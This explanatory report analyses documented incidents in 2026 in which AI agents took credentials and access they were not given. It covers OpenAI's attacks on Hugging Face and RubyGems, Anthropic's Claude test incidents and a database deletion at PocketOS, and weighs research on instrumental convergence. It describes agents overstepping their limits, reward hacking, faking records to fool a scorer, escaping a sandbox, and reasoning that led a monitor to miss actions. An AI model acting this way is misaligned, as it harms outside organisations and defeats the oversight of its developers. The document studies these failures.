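During the overnight clean-up, OpenAI's staff also shut down six groups of containers that models had created. The company does not say which runs made the 22 administrator accounts its staff removed. One of the accounts dated from 19 July, but others may have been older.

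This account comes from OpenAI alone, but Wijk and colleagues saw some messages from after 13 July. These showed a new group of agents rediscovering the old board and adopting the earlier agents' method of signing messages. This is independent evidence that what one group left behind could influence the next.

### When a finding outlives the run that made it

The July events show that access can build up across many agents, even if none of them runs for long, as well as in a single agent that keeps running. Agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased part of an agent's memory but left its messages on the board. Some agents began to back up their notes there. Many of the most active agents stopped on 12 July, but the credentials they had posted remained.

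OpenAI itself had started the runs that inherited this access. In such a case, a developer can stop the activity by stopping all its agents. But if it starts new agents without cleaning the shared storage and replacing the stolen credentials, they may be able to continue where the earlier ones left off.

Revoking stolen credentials and erasing the messages that contain them can both keep other agents from using them. When Hugging Face revoked its stolen credentials, the copies on the message board became useless. OpenAI erased the board, including the credentials on it, when it rebuilt the package server on 6 July, and the company believed that it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But this didn't remove the agents' tendency to build such a board, and they were leaving messages on the new server by 8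 July. OpenAI thinks that training had probably made the idea more obvious to them, since agents had sometimes earned rewards after using improvised channels.

A stolen signing key makes the clean-up harder. The agents of 19 July could issue themselves a new administrator token at any time, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Cancelling a single token would have achieved little while the server still trusted the key.

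## What do the other documented cases show?

OpenAI's agents worked in large groups and shared the credentials they found. In most of the other public cases, an agent working alone came across a credential and used it, usually during a test. Several of these cases became known only because the July attack led other developers to check their records.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began its check on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs. The two affected organisations it managed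 to contact had not noticed anything.

This first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic came across more runs with internet access, and among them found a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. In September, Anthropic reported that this wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

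All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions didn't limit where Claude could search. As in OpenAI's test, the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

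Anthropic is most worried about the run by Claude Mythos 5. The model found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet, which the test's designers didn't know about. It then decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Registering required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

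The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get into the company's live database. The model had no information about this company when it published the package.

The second model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 other machines, and used access tokens and passwords to get into neighbouring systems and their cloud accounts. At one point it defended taking over exposed cloud infrastructure as a legitimate part of the challenge, arguing that it would otherwise have no flag. It later recognised a real company's name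 and stopped.

That ending may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Across four runs, it collected credentials for the company's application and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In one run, it also deleted a user's account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

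The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. It also got onto a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, where it found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, read one person's personal information and changed settings to make the system easier to reach. The attack ended only when the run reached its budget, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also reports.

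### Was it an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", putting most of the blame on the test set-up. The models had been told to attack something and that they could not reach real systems, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. The models also had not "escaped", because their environment was already online, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

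Some outside commentary also emphasised the environment. BTW Media argued that the common defect was the lack of an independent system to decide whether a destination and an action were authorised. Such a system would have protected the real companies whatever Claude believed about them.

In September, Anthropic largely withdrew its July interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now also attributes the incidents to biased reasoning by the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and to their recklessness in pursuit of the task.

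The main evidence comes from experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed the responses from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the network was real, and let the model continue from there. At the point where Mythos 5 was settling on its plan, the edit increased how often it acknowledged that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated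 way to do the same thing.

Better evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already accepted that it was. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of that 23% it only read information. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero. For this model, a clear rule about permission would probably have helped more than a more accurate description of the network.

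The revised account got little public criticism. noze's company blog post *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes the contrast between 79% and 1% and a related finding about monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning firmly described everything as simulated, which led the monitor to treat it that way too.

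The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which seems right, but the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going as the evidence mounted. The replays also have a weakness, because each starts from a transcript in which the model has already left its intended environment, and models tend to continue what they have been doing.

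A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute also counts against a purely operational explanation. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access and found unsanctioned actions in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to its report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. In the worst case, it used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute isn't sure how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people.

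Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Gemini and the credentials in a public repository

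Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, also in a test run by Irregular. In one case, it guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two, it entered protected systems with credentials it found in a public repository. Both are cases of exposure, like that of the Hugging Face users' tokens that OpenAI's agents found. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

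Models from Meta and OpenAI also attacked real targets during tests by Irregular. Each developer said its model exploited a weakness in a website or another company's systems, and neither mentioned a credential in the statements that Willison reproduces. These incidents are evidence about badly isolated tests, but they don't show what an agent does with a credential.

### A token meant for another purpose at PocketOS

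In the PocketOS case, which happened outside a hacking test, a coding agent found a token meant for another purpose and used it to delete the company's production database.

The deletion succeeded, so the token must have permitted far more than its purpose required. The agent didn't have to bypass any protection. As with the forgotten key on a developer's laptop, it is hard to say whether this was misuse or exposure, but a narrower token would have prevented the damage.

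The agent gained no computing power or running copies from the deletion. The case still matters for judging Anthropic's claim about ordinary use, because nobody had told the agent to attack anything. It shows that an agent only trying to finish a job can do serious harm with a credential it happens to find.

### RubyGems and an Australian government site

On 11 and 12 May 2026, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the main registry for software written in Ruby. The registry's maintainers stopped new registrations for four days. Security companies were puzzled because the packages mostly collected publicly available documents from British local government websites.

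Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents had used the same methods as OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. It said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to "retrieve public information", as quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026).

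The agents did most of this without using anyone else's credentials. They registered large numbers of accounts of their own by getting around the site's email check. They also got a connected documentation service to run their code, which gave them a little computing power and a way to fetch web pages.

But the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys, which would be far more serious because such a key can let its holder publish software under the owner's name. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempt succeeded. They also don't know why the agents tried, because they worked from the uploaded packages and could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning.

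The agents tried to exploit a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, according to Willison (2026). RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, reports no sign that anyone had used a leaked key maliciously. This is only mildly reassuring, because the maintainers had logs for just a short recent period and did not yet know about the agents' attempt.

OpenAI's agents also reached an Australian government site. The journalist Victoria Kim, whom Willison quotes, called this "the Medicare breach", after Australia's public health insurance scheme. She reported that OpenAI has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training if models misuse the internet. The quoted passage doesn't mention a credential, so the breach can't yet count as a case of access through stolen credentials.

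### An attacker's agent, and a disputed case at Meta

In May 2026, the security company Sysdig described an intrusion in which a human attacker used an agent to harvest cloud credentials. Researchers distinguish between a system's capability (what it can do when it tries) and its propensity (whether it tries without being told to). The Sysdig case is evidence only of capability, because a person decided to carry out the attack. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to, which is evidence of both.

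Accounts differ on whether Meta's agent misused access in an internal incident in March 2026, which was separate from the test by Irregular. If it didn't, the incident involved an agent and a security problem but isn't a case of an agent using credentials in a way nobody intended.

### The cases compared

The table groups together runs that attacked the same target and includes the theft of METR's key.

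| Case | Credential | Situation | What the agent gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May to July | User tokens, production credentials, signing keys | Exposure and misuse of granted access, then theft | Private data and code, administrator access, some computing power |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's access credentials | Theft | The company's live database |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Access tokens and passwords | Theft | Neighbouring systems and cloud accounts |
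| Claude Opus 4.7 | Application and infrastructure credentials | Theft | Credentials and user data |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Password in a file | Theft | Administrator access, more credentials, personal information |
| Gemini, two companies | Credentials in a public repository | Exposure | Access to protected systems |
| Gemini, third company | Guessed password | Break-in by guessing | Access to a protected system |
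| PocketOS | Token meant for another purpose | Misuse or exposure | Power to delete a database |
| RubyGems | Users' API keys | Attempted theft | Nothing confirmed from the keys |
| Australian government site | None reported | Unclear | Access to the site |
| Sysdig's case | Cloud credentials | Theft by a human using an agent | Credentials, for the attacker |
| Meta's internal incident | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
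| METR | API key for public models | Theft by a human from an agent | Nothing; the thief gained use of the models |

No public evidence shows that an agent in any of these cases sought resources for its own continued operation. Mythos 5's search for money comes closest, but the money was for a phone number that would help it finish the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. The ROME agent acquired resources more directly, by diverting its developers' chips to mining cryptocurrency, but that case did not involve a stolen key.

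The absence of such a case is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators usually need an agent's instructions and reasoning to judge what it was trying to do, and the developer holds both. In the RubyGems case, outsiders could reconstruct what the agents had uploaded but not why they had tried to get the keys.

Developers also choose what to publish. Google knew about Gemini's intrusions in July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped. People in the RubyGems community told Kitts and colleagues that OpenAI had never informed them it was responsible for the attack. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet.

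NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passing remark by Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when Anthropic's own staff were trying out the model. The phrase could cover anything from a clumsy shortcut to a serious theft, so it is too vague to add to the table.

Outside reviewers may not be free to fill these gaps. When METR's researchers wrote the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but other developers might not do the same. METR has also checked its own tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

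For the same reasons, dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs does not give a meaningful failure rate. BTW Media notes that the runs differed in model, test and configuration. The four Opus 4.7 runs also shared one badly chosen company name, so they are closer to one accident than to four. All of Anthropic's and Google's incidents occurred in Irregular's tests, so much of the table reflects how that one company connected its machines.

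## Why would an agent take access it was not given?

Nobody has shown that any agent in the public cases wanted credentials to keep itself running, but hundreds of agents looked for them when no human had asked them to.

Researchers have offered two explanations. One, called instrumental convergence, is that resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. People worked out this theory years before anyone could build such agents. The other explanation is that the agents had learned during training to try to use any tool they could find, because this had often earned them a reward. The evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI, which reviewed its training records after the July attack.

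### Why almost any goal might call for resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. Bostrom starts from the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an intelligent agent could have any goal. If that is right, no one can infer an agent's ultimate goals from its intelligence.

Bostrom thinks that an agent, whatever its goal, is more likely to achieve it if the agent survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. Even this agent would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since more machines can calculate more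 digits.

The argument applies well to credentials. An administrator's token, though no use in itself, lets an agent do many more things, some of which will probably help with whatever task it has.

### Counting the options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument. They model an environment as a finite set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

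Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent then choose any one of outcomes B, C and D. We don't know what the agent values, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties too unlikely to matter.

Each of the four outcomes has a 1/4 chance of having the highest value. The first action is best only if A has the highest value. The second is best if B, C or D does, which has a probability of 3/4. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. If the second action leads to a choice of *k* outcomes, it is best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

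Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent would collect from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of B, C and D is worth 3/4 on average. So the second action leads to more power, and is also more often the best choice.

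The theorem doesn't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 lands on A in six of these and on B, C or D in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for much larger environments, if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind the other. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

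This reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off stays in a single state, much like outcome A, while a running agent can usually reach many. For most reward functions, a policy that maximises long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown. The same is true in the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

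Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose a good reward function rather than pick one at random. If the designers in the small example reward only A, the agent takes the first action every time. The figure of 3/4 applies to an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals, and an observer who knows the agent's task has some information about them.

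### From useful to likely

Gallow mainly objects to the inference that an agent will seek something because having it would help. Resources might be useful, but getting them takes time and effort, and the attempt may fail. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet it can be rational not to spend the time it would take to become one. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to collect resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

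To see how much of the thesis holds, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and works out which choices those desires would favour. In a single decision between two actions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Biases appear when there are more than two actions or when one choice leads to another. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to choose actions that give it more choices later.

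The last of these is the same effect as in the small example. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. If many prizes are still to come, it will almost certainly wait, because only one of its possible plans takes the first prize.

But having more choices later doesn't always mean having more resources, or even surviving. In another of Gallow's cases, the agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Similarly, a stolen credential might give an agent many new actions, but it might also set off an alarm that ends the run.

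Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents usually have several goals. Thorstad could use money for many goals but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of concern for other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for an AI catastrophe depend on the third claim, but Thorstad finds that they mostly support the first.

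Thorstad also argues that language models understand human morality too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. To illustrate, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

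The July attack makes this kind of evidence look rather weak. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and citing "peers doing it". So a model can understand a rule and still break it during a long task. The attack is not evidence for Thorstad's third claim, though, because nothing the agents did came near that scale.

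In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the thesis with more general mathematics, which covers any finite series of choices and any ranking of the final outcomes. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals under several definitions of power. However, no definition that makes power useful in this way can rank every pair of options by how much power they give. For example, it might be impossible to say whether a key to a cloud account or a key to a private dataset gives an agent more power, since that depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but no agent in the public cases had such a chance.

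*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to derive the incentive from assumptions about an agent's persistence, without relying on random goals. It still concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a pull but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems right to me. The general argument gives a reason to expect some pull towards resources, but we need evidence about particular agents to judge how strong that pull is compared with the drawbacks.

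Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that resources "promote" an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks whether philosophers' existing accounts of promotion, such as raising the probability that a goal comes about, can support the argument.

### Optimal policies and trained models

The theorem also describes agents that follow an optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved, and nobody has built such an agent. Language models come from imperfect training and may not be maximising anything in particular. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to still apply.

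Later work has narrowed the gap somewhat. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites one theorem that extends the results to some suboptimal policies and another about agents that have learned goals of their own. Neither theorem establishes which goals a model will learn from a particular course of training.

Turner has since become one of the critics and considers the focus on optimal policies a mistake. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without being prompted to pursue some large project. Turner worries more about people who build agents from these models and give them such projects. The July agents fall between these two cases, because their tasks were narrow but OpenAI had given them tools and, in some cases, enough budget to work for days.

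*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also suggests how a trained model could come to seek power without reasoning about goals in general. Gaining power often produces useful results, which training rewards. If the trainers penalise the behaviour whenever they see it, they may end up rewarding the agent for doing it where they aren't looking.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In an old example that Thorstad retells, an agent was supposed to limit the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

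OpenAI found more elaborate cases in the training of the models behind the July attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a way into the environment that stored this copy, copied the answer exactly and received a reward.

Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. OpenAI says that in cases like this the model was rewarded for probing infrastructure it was not supposed to use.

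The second case resembles what happened later with credentials. The agent found permissions nobody had meant it to have and used them for a trivial purpose. A task that the intended tools could not complete and a grader that checked only the result were enough to lead to this, without any general desire for power.

OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the July models, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Unauthorised probing of infrastructure also increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat in one such run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

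If the rewards were teaching the behaviour, it should increase during training. An increase doesn't prove that they were, because the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model would find more openings even if it were no more inclined to look for them. A cleaner test would be to train the same model again without those rewards and compare the two.

OpenAI tries to repair tasks that can't be solved as intended, but says it can't catch them all because its training is so large and the infrastructure has so many small faults. It also isn't always clear what to penalise, since people often want an agent to find a shortcut.

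### Stuck agents and long runs

OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This pattern doesn't fit a general drive to gain access, since agents with such a drive might be expected to look for access whether or not they could solve their tasks.

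This fits the learned explanation well. In training, agents had probed their surroundings most often when the expected tools were missing or broken, and an impossible task puts an agent in a similar position. But Gallow's milk example would support a similar prediction, because an agent that can finish its task directly has little reason to collect resources first. The figures therefore count against the idea that agents always want more access, but not against the idea that they seek it when it seems useful.

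Running time may also explain part of the pattern. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so a stuck agent runs longer and has more time to come across the message board.

The figures on reasoning effort raise the same difficulty. OpenAI gave agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem, and some allowances were far larger than any its customers can buy. Agents with larger allowances were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually to take part in the message board. OpenAI believes persistence led them to try increasingly extreme methods. They may instead have had more opportunities, though probably both contributed.

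### What the agents said they wanted

Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, so they could look at the agents' reasons more directly. They took 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined, and had AI models label the one or more reasons each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
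|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest here to the resource-seeking that Bostrom described, but this was rarely the main motive. When the AI models picked each agent's primary motive, about 60% of agents wanted to understand the scoring and roughly 30% wanted solutions or records, which leaves about 10% for all the other motives in the table.

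The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The sample also leaves out the agents that began searching for Hugging Face credentials two days earlier. However, the first of those agents was looking for records of another model's attempts, which suggests the same conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had concluded from the published paper about the test that the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag illegitimately.

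They were wrong, because OpenAI's scorer did not read those records. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it had worked out, so a large part of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist. This is hard to explain as a pursuit of access for its own sake, because an agent that mainly wanted more computing power or credentials would have had little reason to care how the test was scored.

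The agent that directed much of the work on the message board also lost interest when access stopped looking useful. It had hoped Hugging Face's infrastructure might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack, which would have let them swap in easier ones. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seems to have given up on attacking Hugging Face.

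Many other agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and hoped only to find something interesting to share. One reasoned that acquiring general-purpose capabilities might be useful to the other agents. This is close to Bostrom's argument, because the agent valued access that might help with many things before it knew which. The two explanations overlap here, since an agent that has learned that extra access tends to be useful may seek it without a specific plan.

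### Self-preservation and helping others

Survival is also on Bostrom's list, and the agents' behaviour on this point was mixed. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances, so that others could learn how the test worked. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early. After others urged it on, it decided that it already had almost no chance of success and that the sacrifice was rational. Another agent removed an experiment it had prepared because the risk to its task was too high.

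Agents in both cases seem to have valued their remaining time mainly as a chance to pass the test. Without that chance, they would have had much less reason to keep running. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats survival as a means to other goals, but it is evidence against a fixed drive to survive.

The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain by their individual tasks. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and Wijk and colleagues did not see them trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Training may explain this too, since OpenAI thinks the habit of working together carried over from its official collaboration tool. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account.

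A few agents held back. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials. Only three to six agents in the whole collection considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did. One of them thought about reporting some exposed credentials but concluded that this was not its task.

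All of this depends on how far an agent's written reasoning reflects the causes of its behaviour. Anthropic withdrew some conclusions about Claude's beliefs because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. The July evidence is somewhat stronger because the agents' actions fit their stated reasons. For instance, they built tools to fake their own records, which makes sense only if they expected a scorer to read those records.

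### A means to a narrow task

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), classifies the July attack and three of Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized resource acquisition". It also says the agents seemed to be focused on completing a task, or appearing to complete it, and not on any broader goal. These statements are compatible because the classification describes what the agents took, not why they took it.

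An agent may take extra access for a minor purpose. In one of IST's examples, an OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could submit its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had been instructed to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

The best-supported explanation is that agents seek access to complete a narrow task, and that training had made them more likely to do so. Instrumental convergence may still explain why training has this effect so easily. Extra access is useful for many different tasks, so a model trained on many tasks will repeatedly be rewarded for using it. The usefulness that Bostrom described would then shape the model through its rewards, whether or not the model ever reasons about resources in general.

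An agent could take access it was not given without having a lasting drive for resources, though it might have one. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting the keys as well. In a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which behaviour that served a purpose in training continues where it no longer does. Thorstad doubts that a language model with broad training would make such a crude mistake, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. Still, a model that has often earned rewards by gaining access could conceivably come to value access in a similar way.

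Better evidence of a lasting drive would be an agent that kept using stolen access after finishing its task, or that looked for access its task did not need. The July records contain few chances to observe the first behavior, because an agent's run usually ended once it submitted its answer.

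## How much computing power can a stolen credential provide?

One stolen API key can provide hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best-documented example is the key that outsiders stole from METR in March 2026. The thieves were people, but a model provider bills the key's owner in the same way whoever uses it, so the case is a good guide to how much an agent could get.

### The METR key

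A METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine and had put the software for managing them on the public internet, behind a Google login. The software, much of it written by an AI, had a fault that silently turned off the login check and left the system open to anyone for several days. METR suspects that attackers found the system by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attackers got one of the agents to reveal its API key, which gave access to METR's general account for public models. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attackers had compromised anything else.

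Attackers who stole an API key from METR used model access worth about $600,000 over three weeks. That figure is the commercial value of the credits and not a direct loss, because the models' developer had given them to METR for free (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

The free credits also help explain why nobody noticed. A paying customer would eventually have seen an alarming bill or run out of money. METR had no such warning, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

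Heavy use was also normal at METR, which runs very large tests, some of them on unreleased models. Its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of which had nothing to do with high use. METR's internal dashboard did not show every user how many requests the provider was rejecting.

In February 2026, someone used a small Mexican company's Google Cloud key to run up a bill of about $82,000 in roughly two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). At about $41,000 a day, the spending was faster than in the theft from METR. But the company had much less reason than METR to expect heavy use, and a bill around 455 times the usual monthly amount is hard to overlook.

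METR's $600,000 averages about $28,600 a day over 21 days. If the provider had enforced a cap of $2,000 a day, the thieves could have used at most $42,000 in that time, or 7% of what they took. This assumes the theft would still have lasted three weeks. A cap might have exposed it sooner, because METR's own tests would have started to fail, but slower use might have gone unnoticed for longer.

If an agent cost $10 an hour in inference to run, $28,600 a day would keep about 120 agents running around the clock, and $2,000 a day would keep about eight running. The $10 rate is only an illustration, since the real cost varies widely with the model and the task.

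### The trade in stolen model access

METR has not said what the thieves used the models for, but there is a market for stolen access to models. LLMjacking is security companies' term for the crime of using someone else's access to large language models without permission, usually at the victim's expense. The name comes from cryptojacking, which is secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

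Most of the figures come from companies that sell security or cloud services and have a commercial interest in the problem. These companies tend to describe cases that they investigated or that involved their own decoys. The figures are therefore useful for judging how large a theft can get, but not how common such thefts are.

The most recent vendor data is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Romano et al., 2026), which draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's security business, handled for clients. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in total at some organisations (Muncaster, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026). In another case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026), or at least 17 calls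 a second on average.

CrowdStrike, another security vendor, investigated a faster burst of requests in May 2026. Business Standard (2026) reports that an attacker with a long-lived key to a cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or almost 1,700 a second. The number of requests is a poor measure of computing power because one request may take far more computation than another and a provider may reject many of them.

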